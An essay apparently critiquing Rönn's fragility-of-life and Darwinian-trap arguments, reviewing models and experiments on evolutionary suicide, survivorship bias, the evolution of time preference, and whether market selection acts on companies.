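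As with the Baltic fishers, this outcome doesn't require impatience. The model therefore supports the claim that competition rewards harming others, although those harmed include the mutant's own descendants.

When Parvinen and Dieckmann removed the direct competition between consumers, the steady decline gave way to swings in both populations, and the crash came at an intensity of only about 0.22. A fishery manager would then have no steady decline to notice and act on.

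### Timid prey

The first model of evolutionary suicide concerned animals that hide too much. Matsuda and Abrams (1994), in *Timid Consumers*, studied prey that can avoid predators only by spending less time looking for food. The density of the prey, *n*, changes like this:

d*n*/d*t* = *n*[*B*(*c*) − *d* − *δn* − *cβp*/(1 + *cβhn*)]

The birth rate *B*(*c*) rises with an animal's foraging effort *c*. The terms *d* and *δn* are deaths from causes other than predators. The last term is the risk of being eaten, which depends on the number of predators *p*, their skill *β* at catching prey, and the time *h* they need to eat and digest each catch. When prey are plentiful, most predators are busy eating, so each prey animal is fairly safe.

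An animal that forages less has fewer young but is less likely to be eaten. If predators are common enough, timid animals take over. But when prey are harder to catch, more predators stay hungry and keep searching, which makes foraging more dangerous for everyone. In effect, each timid animal passes part of its risk to the others. The added danger favors even more hiding, and the population shrinks as hiding increases.

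A small difference in predator density can decide whether the prey survive. In an example that uses Matsuda and Abrams's values for the prey, foraging effort starts at 10. If predator density is 0.40, effort falls to about 3.4 and stays there, while the prey decline from 2.7 to 2.0. If predator density is 0.444, effort keeps falling. The prey are down to 1.7 when effort reaches 3, and to 0.67 when it reaches 1.5. Just below 1.5, deaths exceed births at every prey density, and the prey die out.

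For the prey to go extinct, the predators must also have something else to eat. If they live only on the evolving prey, they become rarer as the prey do, and the pressure eases before the prey disappear. Rönn, who uses this model as evidence, says that the predators depending on the prey die out too, but the original model rules out extinction when the predators have no other food.

Vitale and Kisdi (2018), in *Evolutionary suicide of prey*, added a second prey species to test how much the result depends on this assumption. In one of their examples, the timid prey still died out when they made up a substantial part of the predators' diet, but only if the predators hunted the two species separately, in different habitats or at different times of day. If all the animals lived together and predators took whatever they met, the more common prey kept the predators busy, which protected the rarer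 one.

### Shrinking without dying out

Most conflicts between individual and common interest probably don't destroy the population. Rankin, Bargum and Kokko (2007), in *The Tragedy of the Commons in Evolutionary Biology*, distinguish a "collapsing" tragedy, which destroys the shared resource, from a "component" tragedy, which only leaves the group worse off. Trees competing for light are an example of a component tragedy. A tree that outgrows its neighbours gets more light, but when they all grow tall, they get no more light than before. The forest survives but produces fewer seeds, because the trees have put energy into wood instead.

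The same selfish behaviour can either harm a group or destroy it. A bee colony needs workers, but a female larva may do better for herself by becoming a queen. In *Melipona* bees, more larvae become queens than is best for the colony, though fewer than would suit the larvae, and the colony survives. In the Cape honey bee, workers may stop helping and reproduce instead until the colony collapses.

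Selfishness usually stops increasing when it starts to harm the selfish individuals themselves. If harvesting harder also took more energy, for instance, the consumers in the first model could settle at an intensity below 4.28. A very large territory is no use to an animal that can't get round it in a day. Relatedness and policing can also stop selfishness from increasing.

A smaller population may still be in danger if another species competes for the same resources. Rankin, López-Sepulcre and colleagues (2007), in *Species-level selection reduces selfishness through competitive exclusion*, modelled a species whose members waste energy fighting one another. In one case, the fighting reduced the species' numbers by only 9 per cent when it lived alone. When the species shared its resources with one that didn't fight, it died out before the fighting reached that level.

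They then simulated communities of species that differed in how much their members could gain from selfishness. Extinction roughly halved the median of that gain among surviving species when each species lived alone, and halved it again when species competed. So selection within species can favour ruinous behaviour while extinction removes the species most prone to it.

Nobody knows how often evolutionary suicide happens in nature. Parvinen and Dieckmann think it may be fairly common, but point out that it is rarely possible to tell from fossils whether a species destroyed itself or died out for another reason. *Approaches to Macroevolution*, a review of evolution above the species level, lists candidates such as large body size in mammals and self-fertilisation in plants. These traits may help individuals while making their species more likely to die out, but that doesn't show that they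 caused an extinction.

### Cheats and acid

The best direct evidence comes from bacteria. When food runs out, tens of thousands of cells of the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* gather into a mound. A small minority become tough spores, and the rest die or remain ordinary cells. *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* describes mutants that make few spores on their own but more than their share in a mixed group. These mutants are cheats in the sense of the donation game, because they benefit from a structure that other cells build.

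In 2003 Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer mixed cheats with normal bacteria and counted both kinds through repeated rounds of starvation and regrowth. The results depended on the strain. Some cheats persisted at high frequency, others died out and left the normal bacteria alive, and in some mixtures the whole population went extinct. Rönn mentions only extinction, which makes the result sound more consistent than it was.

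These bacteria can also destroy themselves without cheating. In *Exploitative and Hierarchical Antagonism in a Cooperative Bacterium*, Fiegna and Velicer (2005) took nine natural strains that could all make spores normally and paired them in every combination. In most pairings the two strains harmed each other, and sometimes no spores survived. But the strains came from distant places and met only because the researchers mixed them.

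In *Ecological suicide in microbes*, Ratzke, Denk and Gore (2018) found a simpler way for a population to go extinct. They grew a soil bacterium, *Paenibacillus*, in a liquid containing 1 per cent glucose, which the bacterium turns into acid. The pH fell from neutral to about 4, too acidic for the species to survive, and after 24 hours they found no living cells. When they added ten times as much buffer, a substance that resists changes in acidity, the bacteria lived. With an intermediate amount, only the cultures that started at low density survived.

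Slowing the bacteria down could therefore save them. They survived on less sugar, and with moderate doses of an antibiotic, alcohol or salt, which would normally harm them.

To find out how common this was, the researchers screened 119 strains from soil and picked those that changed the acidity most. Of the 21 in their published comparison, 5 died with little buffer but grew with more. Because the strains were chosen for their strong effect on their surroundings, this high proportion is not an estimate for soil bacteria in general.

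The experiment also shows extinction but not how the behavior that caused it evolved, since no mutant spread through the cultures. Ratzke and colleagues suggest that a cell gains by using sugar quickly even if this kills the population, but they call this speculation. A test would be to grow fast and slow sugar users together and see whether the fast ones take over before the acid kills both.

### Ten billion sealed rooms

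Rönn extends the idea from populations to life as a whole. His fragility of life hypothesis is that life could destroy itself, because selection can favour mutations that succeed at first and later destroy everything around them. In *The Fragility of Life Hypothesis and the Evolution of Cooperation* he borrows an image from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who compared inventions to balls drawn from an urn. For Rönn, a grey ball is an evolutionary innovation that does damage but lets life continue, such as a virus, while a black ball would end all life. Nobody could find a black ball in their own planet's history, because no life would have survived it.

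He asks the reader to imagine 10 billion sealed rooms, each with its own ecosystem. In every generation, a sixth of the population is born with a "kamikaze gene" that makes its carriers consume resources until nothing is left. After 126 generations, only one room still contains life. Its inhabitants see a long, stable history and don't know that they survived by luck.

The arithmetic works if a sixth of the remaining rooms die in each generation:

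10,000,000,000 × (5/6)¹²⁶ ≈ 1.05

The calculation doesn't work if the gene appears in a sixth of the individuals, as Rönn's wording implies. Every reasonably large room would then contain carriers in the first generation, and if the gene spreads and destroys populations, all those rooms would die out. The figure of one surviving room is also an average. If the rooms die independently, there is about a 35 per cent chance that none survives.

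### What survivors can infer

The inhabitants of the last room would badly underestimate their danger if they relied on their history. A standard rule for estimating the chance of something that hasn't happened in 126 trials gives 1 in 128, but their actual chance of destruction in the next generation is 1 in 6.

Their mistake is survivorship bias, which means drawing conclusions from the cases that survived while forgetting those that didn't. Rönn illustrates it with the statistician Abraham Wald, who advised the Allies on aircraft armour in the Second World War. The planes that returned were damaged mostly in the wings and tail. Wald recommended armouring the places without damage, because planes hit there had crashed.

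Survivorship bias is a good reason not to treat Earth's long history as proof that life is resilient, but it gives us no reason to think life is fragile. If only one room in a thousand died in each generation, about 8.8 billion would be left after 126 generations, and the people in each would have the same uneventful history as those in Rönn's last room. Some philosophers think being alive is evidence for the safer universe because it contains many more survivors, while others disagree. We can't tell from the history alone whether life is resilient or fragile, and Rönn says he doesn't know whether his hypothesis is true.

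Wald was in a better position than we are, because the Allies knew how many planes had taken off, whereas nobody knows how many planets life has begun on.

The bias also applies only to disasters that would have left nobody to observe them. Researchers can watch a culture of *Paenibacillus* die, and palaeontologists can count extinct species, so observation can show how often life destroys part of itself. It is harder to draw conclusions from this about the destruction of all life, and for that Rönn relies mainly on mass extinctions and the apparent absence of aliens.

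### Mass extinctions and the silent sky

Drawing on the palaeontologist Peter Ward, Rönn lists six episodes in which living things may have caused mass extinctions. In the earliest, about 2.4 billion years ago, cyanobacteria began to release oxygen, which was poisonous to many other organisms. In others, the spread of land plants may have cooled the climate or depleted the oxygen in the seas.

The causes of several of these events are uncertain, and Rönn labels his explanations as hypotheses. Most geologists blame enormous volcanic eruptions for the extinctions at the end of the Permian and the Triassic. Rönn's account of both also begins with volcanic activity, but gives bacteria a part in what followed. His list leaves out the extinction of the dinosaurs, which most researchers blame on an asteroid.

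Even if he is right about all six, they are cases of organisms doing great harm to others while thriving themselves, not of evolutionary suicide. Cyanobacteria are still abundant 2.4 billion years later, and land plants are also abundant today.

Rönn argues that a civilisation could colonise the galaxy within a few million years, yet we see no sign of one, so perhaps life usually destroys itself first. But we would also see no sign of one if life hardly ever began, or if it nearly always stayed microbial. Rönn, citing the biochemist Nick Lane, thinks life may start easily, but it could still nearly always stay microbial. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argued in 2018 that so much about the steps to intelligent life is uncertain that an empty galaxy shouldn't surprise us. If they are right, the lack of visible civilisations gives Rönn's hypothesis little support.

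### Diversity and survival

Rönn gave a strong argument against the hypothesis when a reader asked for one. If life is diverse enough, it would be hard for a kamikaze mutant to kill every kind of organism, and whatever survives can multiply again. He added that the standard equations for competing species suggest populations would then stabilise. That goes a little too far, since with three or more competitors those equations can also produce endless cycles, but his argument only requires that some life survives.

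The bacteria show why diversity matters. *Modifying and reacting to the environmental pH can drive bacterial interactions* describes *Pseudomonas veronii*, which has the opposite problem to *Paenibacillus*. It prefers acidic conditions but makes its surroundings alkaline, and can die out as a result. A change that kills one species may suit another, but in a tube with only one species, no other can take over. A black ball, however, would have to kill organisms with very different needs at the surface, in the deep sea and underground.

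In 2014 the evolutionary biologist W. Ford Doolittle argued that natural selection doesn't require reproduction. If things differ in how well they last, the features that help them last become more common among those that remain. Biospheres don't reproduce, but some can outlast others, so a planet's long history of life might reflect sturdiness as well as luck.

Suppose half of Rönn's rooms have a 1 in 6 chance of being wiped out in each generation and the other half have a 1 in 100 chance. After 126 generations, about 1.4 billion of the safer rooms remain, and the expected number of dangerous rooms is 0.5. Someone alive then is almost certainly in a safer room and can reasonably expect it to last. Rönn rules this out by giving every room the same risk.

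Selection by survival is weaker than ordinary selection. It can discard fragile biospheres, but it can't combine the best features of two sturdy ones or improve on them in the next generation. It also works only on dangers that the survivors have already faced. Rönn's last piece of evidence is the number of times accidents and false alarms nearly led to nuclear war, and we can learn very little about that risk from the fact that life has survived viruses and predators for billions of years.

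## How far ahead natural selection makes organisms look

Natural selection has no foresight, and Rönn argues that it therefore favours short-term thinking. But it can still produce animals that prepare for the future. The anthropologist Alan Rogers points out in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* (1994) that every animal that builds a nest or a burrow gives up something now for a later reward. Its ancestors left more young because they did the same. Selection acts on such past results, so it favours patience when patience leads to more young, as it often does.

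Villmoare, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary origins of temporal discounting*, take a view closer to Rönn's. Animals' bodies develop efficiently over months or years, yet animals often prefer a small reward now to a larger one later. Villmoare and colleagues think this preference is often a mistake, and that it persists because selection can only partly prepare animals for events that are hard to predict. That would explain some impatience, but not how much to expect. To work that out, biologists and economists calculate how large a delayed reward has to be before selection favours waiting for it.

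### The cost of delaying a birth

The standard calculation measures rewards in offspring. In the model of Robson and Samuelson (2008), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, an animal has *x*₁ young on average at age one, *x*₂ at age two and so on. Every animal, including the newborn, survives to the next year with probability *S*. A type that breeds on this schedule eventually multiplies by the same factor, *φ*, each year. If we write *Φ* for *φ*/*S*, the schedule determines *Φ* through the equation:

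*Φ* = *x*₁ + *x*₂/*Φ* + *x*₃/*Φ*² + …

The type with the highest *φ* takes over. Each year of delay divides the value of a birth by *Φ* once more, so an animal that gives up one birth this year needs *Φ* births next year to make up for it. Taking logarithms gives the discount rate:

discount rate = ln *Φ* = ln *φ* − ln *S*

Here ln *φ* is the growth rate of the population and −ln *S* is the death rate. When they are small, both are close to ordinary yearly percentages. An animal that waits to breed falls behind because the population grows in the meantime, which makes one more offspring a smaller share of it, and because the animal may die before it breeds.

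Suppose early breeders have two young at age one and then stop, while late breeders have three at age two. For the early breeders *Φ* is 2, and for the late breeders it is the square root of 3, about 1.73. The late breeders have more young but lose the competition, and they would need four to match the early breeders.

In this model, a more dangerous world does not make animals less patient. If 60 per cent of animals survive each year, the early breeders grow by 20 per cent a year and the late breeders by 4 per cent. If only half survive, the early breeders hold steady and the late breeders shrink by 13 per cent. In both cases the late breeders would need four young to match the early breeders. The extra deaths make waiting riskier, but they also slow the growth of the early breeders' families, and the two effects cancel exactly.

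They cancel because the danger is the same at every age. If the late breeders have five young instead of three, and half of all animals survive each year, the late breeders grow in number by 12 per cent a year and beat the early breeders. But if survival between the ages of one and two falls to a quarter, while newborns survive as before, the late breeders shrink by 21 per cent a year. The early breeders still hold steady because they have already bred by that age. Danger to adults who are waiting to breed therefore does favour impatience. Robson and Samuelson cite a finding that women in Chicago neighbourhoods with higher death rates tend to have children earlier. This fits the second version of the model, although poverty could contribute to both the higher death rates and the earlier births.

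### Predicted and measured discount rates

The anthropologists Michael Gurven and Hillard Kaplan used data from present-day hunter-gatherers to estimate death rates in the human past. About 1 per cent of ten-year-olds and 4 per cent of sixty-year-olds died each year. Average population growth over two million years was close to zero. Adding the death rate to the growth rate gives a predicted discount rate of 1 to 4 per cent a year.

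At a discount rate of 2 per cent a year, a benefit counts for about half after 35 years, 14 per cent after 100 years and less than 0.01 per cent after 500. A mine owner in Picher in 1920 who used this rate and expected to bear the harm himself would have counted harm in 1990 at a quarter of its full weight, enough to justify some spending on prevention.

People seem to be much less patient than this. Robson and Samuelson cite estimates as high as 12 to 20 per cent a year, from work by the economist Emily Lawrance. Over a few decades the difference is enormous:

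| Yearly discount rate | Weight after 10 years | After 35 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 50% | 14% |
| 4% | 68% | 25% | 2% |
| 12% | 32% | 2% | 0.001% |
| 20% | 16% | 0.2% | under 0.0001% |

Part of the gap may come from the measurements. Lawrance found higher rates among poorer American households, but a family that can't borrow may spend what it has today without caring any less about next year. Her estimates also concern money, while the model concerns births. Robson and Samuelson assume, without testing it, that selection gave people tastes for food, shelter and status that roughly match the effect of those goods on reproduction.

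### Good years and bad years

Robson and Samuelson attribute the gap to events that strike many people at once, such as droughts, epidemics and failed harvests. Suppose a population multiplies by 1.5 in good years, when nobody dies. In bad years, which are equally common, 60 per cent die, so the population multiplies by 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6.

The average of 1.5 and 0.6 is 1.05. If each family has its good and bad years independently of the others, about half the families do well in any year, and a large population grows by 5 per cent a year. If all the families have the same good and bad years, the population multiplies by 1.5 in good years and by 0.6 in bad ones. One good year and one bad year together multiply it by 0.9, so it shrinks by about 5 per cent a year. After a century, the first population is about 130 times its original size, while the second has typically fallen to half a per cent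 of its own.

The arithmetic mean of 1.5 and 0.6 is 1.05, and their geometric mean, the square root of 1.5 × 0.6, is about 0.95. Growth over many years follows the geometric mean because each year's change multiplies the previous year's result.

Shared disasters, however, don't change how many births next year it takes to replace one this year. A drought kills the same fraction of the adults who waited to breed as of the young whose parents didn't wait, so the number is 1.5 in good and bad years alike. A scientist who knew only the long-run record would divide the population's yearly growth factor, 0.95, by the average survival rate, 70 per cent, and get only 1.36. Shared risk therefore leaves the discount rate unchanged but lowers the actual growth rate, so the sum of the growth rate and the death rate falls below the discount rate.

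Human populations may also have grown for long periods and then crashed. That could explain why present-day hunter-gatherer groups often grow by more than 2 per cent a year, a rate the species can't have sustained for two million years. If the crashes struck all ages alike, the discount rate depends on the growth rate between crashes. Two per cent growth plus 1 to 4 per cent mortality gives a discount rate of 3 to 6 per cent.

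That closes only part of the gap. To reach 12 per cent with mortality of 4 per cent, a population would have to grow by 8 per cent a year between crashes, doubling in about nine years, which is faster than people can have children. In *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, Robson and Robalino (2025) conclude that the evolved rate can account for "moderate" modern observations, but they don't extend this to the highest ones.

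The theory of shared risk is also still disputed. Robatto and Szentes showed in 2013 that the difference between shared and individual risk disappears if births and deaths happen continuously and don't depend on age. Robson and Samuelson replied in 2019 that the difference generally returns when births and deaths do depend on age. In experiments by Oprea and Robalino (2024), people treated a risk differently when everyone in the laboratory shared it. This supports the idea that people distinguish between the two kinds of risk, but the experiments didn't test whether shared risk explains their impatience.

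### Children and later descendants

An individual can delay having offspring by only a few decades, so to explain concern for the more distant future, a model has to include what parents leave to their descendants.

Rogers considered a mother who can use a resource herself or save it for her daughter. The daughter will receive it at the age her mother is now, so it will help her reproduce as much as it would help her mother now. But she has only a one-half chance of carrying any particular gene of her mother's. A gene for saving therefore breaks even if the resource doubles in value within a generation. In Taiwan in 1906 a generation was 28.9 years, so the resource would have to grow by 2.4 per cent a year (ln 2 / 28.9 = 0.024). Rogers concluded that real (after-inflation) interest rates should be about 2 per cent in the long run, and noted that they were.

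Robson and Szentes (2008), in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection: Comment*, admired Rogers's approach but found that the 2 per cent interest rate does not follow from it. The calculation requires mothers to save for their daughters in this way until saving a little more would bring no further gain. In Robson and Szentes's worked example, mothers give resources to their newborn children but save nothing for a daughter to use at the mother's present age, so relatedness alone doesn't determine the interest rate.

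A simpler difficulty is that a single interest rate can't fit mothers of different ages. If a mother saves a sum for her newborn daughter until the girl reaches the mother's present age, a mother of 20 waits 20 years and a mother of 30 waits 30. Doubling the sum takes interest of about 3.5 per cent in the first case and 2.3 per cent in the second. Robson and Szentes also object that Rogers assumed all children have equal prospects, although some inherit more than others, and that he left out the chance of a daughter dying before she receives anything.

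Rogers also predicted that young adults should be the most impatient. By his calculation, a woman of 20 should discount a five-year delay at about 6 per cent a year and a twenty-year delay at about 3 per cent. The corrected model in *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference* (Robson, Szentes and Iantchev, 2012) also allows for younger people who are "too impatient" and older people who are "too patient". The models differ on the rest of life. Rogers expected children to discount slowly, whereas Chu, Chien and Lee (2008), in *The Evolutionary Theory of Time Preferences and Intergenerational Transfers*, expect discount rates to be high at the beginning and end of life and lower in between.

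An earlier model gives later generations much more weight. Hansson and Stuart (1990), in *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, found that selection favours people who act as if to maximise the welfare per person of all generations, without discounting later ones. Collins (2013) writes in *Natural selection and saving* that the resulting discount rate equals long-run population growth, which Hansson and Stuart put at between zero and a few per cent a year.

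Rogers attributes the difference to their assumption that children are genetic copies of their parents. But even with ordinary inheritance, much depends on how many descendants benefit. A grandchild has a one-in-four chance of carrying a particular gene of a grandparent's. In a population of constant size, though, people have four grandchildren on average, so a gain for each of them counts as much in total as the same gain for the grandparent. A habit that helps every descendant therefore keeps its genetic value over the generations, whereas a tool that only one heir can use loses half its value with each generation.

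*The evolution of intergenerational discounting in offspring quality* (2005) points out that mutation, sex and recombination (the reshuffling of genes between generations) break up long-term genetic relations between ancestors and descendants. A calculation that assumes a trait passes down intact may therefore overstate how strongly selection favours helping distant descendants.

Selection does not favor protecting shared resources in any of these models. A clean river benefits polluters' grandchildren as much as other people's, so keeping it clean gives no family an advantage, even if the discount rate is zero. Likewise, when the food supply collapses in Parvinen and Dieckmann's model, restrained and greedy consumers both starve.

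### Whether people are becoming more patient

Rogers assumed that human patience had already reached its evolutionary equilibrium. Stefanski and Trew (2023), in *Selection, Patience, and the Interest Rate*, argue that selection has been making people more patient within recorded history. Real interest rates have fallen from 11 or 12 per cent in the fourteenth century to 2 or 3 per cent today. In a standard economic model, the interest rate is the growth rate of consumption plus a term for impatience. Growth was close to zero until about 1800, so they attribute the fall to declining impatience.

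Their explanation works only if patience varies between people, passes from parents to children through genes or upbringing, and goes with larger families. They cite evidence for all three conditions. In German survey data, they find that people who describe themselves as more patient have more children, even after allowing for age and income. In their model of family size, which uses the measured variation in patience, selection could explain most of the fall in interest rates over seven centuries.

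The weakest part of Stefanski and Trew's argument is the link between patience and family size, because the direct evidence comes from living people and we can infer little from it about medieval parents. Interest rates may also have fallen because lenders came to trust borrowers and courts more. But if they are right, competition between families has favoured looking further ahead, the opposite of what Rönn's argument implies.

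### Rewards that may disappear

An animal may also refuse to wait because the reward might not be there later. A rival may eat stored food, or a predator may block the way to it. If the risk of loss is a constant *λ* per year, the chance that the reward is still available after *t* years is e^(−*λt*), and its expected value falls by the same percentage with each year of delay.

In 1998 Peter Sozou worked out what happens when the animal doesn't know *λ*. It should then average over the possible risks. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* gives his result. If the possible risks follow an exponential distribution, in which low risks are more likely than high ones, and *k* is their average, a reward of 1 after *t* years is worth:

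1/(1 + *kt*)

If a reward has a known 10 per cent a year risk of being lost, it is worth 37 per cent of its full value after 10 years and 0.005 per cent after 100. If the risk is uncertain and 10 per cent is the average of the possibilities, the reward is worth 50 per cent after 10 years and 9 per cent after 100. A reward that has lasted for decades was probably never in much danger, so each further year of waiting reduces its value by a smaller proportion. Economists call this pattern, in which people discount the near future more steeply than the distant future, present bias. It makes immediate rewards tempting, but it gives a benefit a century away far more weight than a constant rate of 10 per cent would.

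People usually associate present bias with broken resolutions, such as Rogers's example of planning on Monday to diet on Tuesday and then eating the cake. Sozou's model doesn't explain these if the animal learns from experience, because an animal that finds the food it planned to leave alone still there a month later has even more reason to think the food is safe. Robson and Samuelson get a different kind of present bias by letting disasters affect some ages more than others. In their model, discount rates fall as a person gets older, but this doesn't produce broken resolutions either, because a choice between having a child at 29 and at 30 looks the same from any earlier age.

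Robson and Samuelson also object to building the risk of losing a reward into the preferences themselves. *Evolution of Impatience* (2015) similarly notes that even a very patient individual will behave impatiently if survival is uncertain. The distinction matters when the danger goes away, because only a patient individual will then wait. If a quota stopped rivals from taking the fish a Baltic skipper spares, a patient skipper would spare them willingly, but a very impatient one would have to be forced.

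Competition might still make creatures impatient by nature. Most models of evolved patience consider an individual choosing alone, and in them selection tends to favour patience. *Evolving to the Impatience Trap* (Levine, Modica and colleagues, 2010) instead models two populations, farmers and sheriffs, that play a game against each other. Selection favoured patience in one population and impatience in the other, and they would have done better the other way round. This is a Darwinian trap caused by the wrong degree of patience, although so far it exists only in a game that economists designed.

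## Does natural selection act on companies?

The biological models may not apply to companies. Viruses and hens inherit much of their behaviour from their parents, but most companies have no parents, and managers can change a company's behaviour from one week to the next. Rönn thinks companies do meet the three conditions for natural selection, though his third condition is the retention of successful traits, not heritability. In his example, one social media platform introduces infinite scroll, or an algorithm that promotes outrage, and its users stay longer. Rivals copy the feature to keep up, until every platform has it.

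The example meets the third condition only if copying counts as retention, since no platform in it goes bankrupt or has offspring. The reader who asked whether Rönn was using "evolution" only by analogy added that nobody explains the business cycle by the frequency of genes. Other readers on the forum LessWrong argued about whether evolution is an "optimisation algorithm" or only a process. One commenter defended purposeful language in biology, arguing that describing living things only by their chemistry would be like describing a computer program by its logic gates. That is a reasonable defence of the vocabulary, but it doesn't show whether companies inherit anything.

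Companies certainly vary. Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015) found in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth* that British manufacturers one standard deviation above their industry's average productivity produced over three times as much value per worker as those one standard deviation below it. It is harder to show that companies keep or pass on what makes them succeed, and that markets reward them for it.

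### Survival without planning

The American economist Armen Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, asked what economists could still predict if no company knew how to maximise its profits. He answered that companies that make a profit survive, whatever their reasoning, and those that make losses disappear. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road had petrol stations. Soon the only travellers still moving would be on that road, and an observer might credit them with foresight.

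In another of Alchian's examples, wages rise and every businessman says he has not changed the size of his workforce. Companies that already used fewer workers for each machine now have a cost advantage, so more of them survive and the average company uses fewer workers than before. Similarly, if dumping waste is cheaper than treating it, dumping can become more common even if no manager decides to dump in order to make money.

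Alchian proposed that imitation, innovation and positive profits are the economic counterparts of heredity, mutation and natural selection. To survive, a company only has to make some profit, and it can do that by outperforming its actual rivals, even if it falls well short of the highest possible profit. A company that pays to treat its waste can therefore survive if its rivals lose as much money through bad management.

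Companies can also survive by luck. Alchian borrowed an example from the French mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss is even with the other player again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs are still playing, and if the players leave the game to their heirs, about a dozen pairs are still playing after a thousand years. So a company's survival for a hundred years doesn't prove that its methods work, and its imitators may copy habits that had nothing to do with its success.

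In 1953 Milton Friedman used selection to defend the standard assumption that companies maximise profits. He argued that companies that don't come close to this are unlikely to stay in business for long, whether they act from calculation, habit or chance. *One analogy can hide another* (2009), a history of Alchian's article, notes that mainstream economists value it as a defence of the same assumption, while evolutionary economists regard it as a revival of their own tradition. Alchian only partly supports the mainstream reading, because he says that selection works only on policies companies have tried, and the best one may not be among them.

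Friedman's argument also requires successful companies to keep doing what made them successful. If a company makes a good choice this year and chooses at random next year, its growth does not make good choices more common. The economist Sidney Winter raised this objection in 1964 and later helped answer it.

### What companies pass on

In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), Winter and Richard Nelson proposed that a company's routines function like genes. Routines are its regular ways of hiring, setting prices, running machines and deciding what to research. They can outlast the people who started them, because many employees know them and new recruits learn them. A company with profitable routines can invest the profits and expand, so that more of the industry's output is produced using those routines, even if the company never creates a subsidiary.

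Geoffrey Hodgson and Thorbjørn Knudsen, in *Darwin's Conjecture* (2010), argue that this is Darwinian evolution in the full sense. In their general Darwinism, variation, selection and inheritance can explain change in any population whose members compete for scarce resources and pass on ways of coping. The details differ from one kind of population to another, and they don't claim that companies have anything like DNA. They also distinguish selection that only removes some existing members from selection that produces new members resembling the successful ones.

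Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, accepts that some companies survive while others are eliminated, but notes that the same is true of stars. Stars that burn out quickly are less likely to be in the sky when we look, yet long-lived stars don't pass on their longevity to new ones. Complex adaptations need many rounds of selection and very accurate copying. DNA makes about one error per hundred million bases in each generation, whereas a spin-off may have little in common with its parent company because CEOs can't copy themselves.

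A simple calculation shows how much accuracy matters. Suppose each round of competition improves the surviving companies by one unit, and the next generation keeps a fraction *h* of everything gained so far. The gain that each new generation starts with never exceeds *h*/(1 − *h*) units, however many rounds there are. If *h* is 0.5, the limit is 1 unit, so a thousand rounds achieve hardly more than the first few. The limit rises to 9 units if *h* is 0.9 and to 99 if *h* is 0.99.

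Yudkowsky concludes that people design the complicated features of companies, and that bankruptcy contributes only a few bits of information (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question). That seems about right. According to earlier research that Dosi and colleagues cite, about half of new companies die within five years, so surviving that long supplies roughly one bit.

One bit may be enough for Rönn's argument, though, because treating waste or dumping it is a yes-or-no choice. Dumping can spread without selection having to produce anything complicated. One of Yudkowsky's readers similarly objected that if a single robot lost the circuit that stops it from copying itself, its descendants could overrun everything after one step of selection. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that selection produced the modern corporation, but a weaker reason to doubt that it can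 spread a simple harmful policy, provided companies stick to their policies.

Some companies keep the same policies from year to year. Huffman, Pierce and colleagues (2026), in *Competition and Anomalies Redux*, followed 4,170 American car dealers that could choose each year between two bonus contracts from the manufacturer. Of the dealers in the scheme, 88.6 per cent kept the same contract from one year to the next. If such a dealer grows, more cars are sold under the contract it chose.

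Another of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out that companies copy one another's successful ideas without anything resembling reproduction. But companies may be slow to copy even a method that works. A commenter replied that few American manufacturers had adopted statistical quality control, which W. Edwards Deming and others had promoted since the 1930s.

### How strongly markets select

If selection among companies is strong, the more productive ones should grow faster and take over their industries. Dosi and colleagues tested this on 36,144 manufacturers in four countries between 2000 and 2007. They first divided each industry's productivity growth into improvements inside companies and the movement of workers towards more productive companies. They then estimated the share of the variation in companies' sales growth that productivity could explain. The percentages are for the median industry.

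| | Companies | Productivity growth due to workers moving between companies | Variation in sales growth explained by productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 15,371 | 10% | 19% |
| Germany | 7,296 | −1% | 18% |
| United Kingdom | 10,428 | 6% | 14% |
| United States | 3,049 | 9% | 15% |

Nearly all the rest of the productivity growth came from companies improving themselves. Selection was no stronger in Britain and America than in the more regulated economies of France and Germany, though it seemed somewhat stronger among small and medium-sized companies than large ones.

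The last column probably makes selection look stronger than it is. Almost all the explained variation came from changes in a company's productivity, and hardly any from how productive it was compared with its rivals. A company that wins a large order sells more with the same staff, so its sales growth and measured productivity rise together, even if no customer chose it for its efficiency.

However, Dosi and colleagues compared companies that may not really compete with each other. Fiat 500s and Ferraris belong to the same industry, but few buyers choose between them. Selection could be strong within each part of the car market and still look weak across the whole market.

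Productivity may also be the wrong thing to measure, since companies close because they lose money. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, studied American industries in which they could observe prices and quantities separately. Efficient producers tend to charge less, so measuring output by revenue understates their efficiency and overstates that of producers that can charge high prices. Efficiency and strong demand both helped producers survive, and earlier research had underestimated both effects because it had mixed them together.

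A company that leaves its waste to others becomes more profitable without becoming more efficient, so markets could select strongly for passing costs to others even if they select poorly for efficiency. However, *Corporate performances and market selection* (Bottazzi, Secchi and colleagues, 2010) found that growth among French and Italian companies was only weakly related to profitability, if at all, so a company that saves money by polluting doesn't necessarily use the money to expand.

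Recent research on growth finds a similar pattern. Using corporate tax records, Yang, Cozzarin and Heinrich (2025) found in *Productivity dispersion and firm growth in Canada* that investment in fixed assets grew fastest among companies of middling productivity. *Scalable versus Productive Technologies* reports that productivity rises with revenue for most companies but falls sharply among the very largest. When these largest companies increase all their inputs together, they gain more output than other companies do.

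Selection may still be stronger over longer periods. Kondziella (2026), in *Recent Changes in Firm Dynamics and the Nature of Rising Firm-Size Dispersion*, found that older Swedish companies of the same age became more unequal in size between 1997 and 2017, while younger ones did not. A model in which productivity differences last and widen reproduced this pattern, but cheaper expansion and barriers to new companies did not. Productivity differences that explain little of a company's growth in one year might therefore matter a good deal over twenty years.

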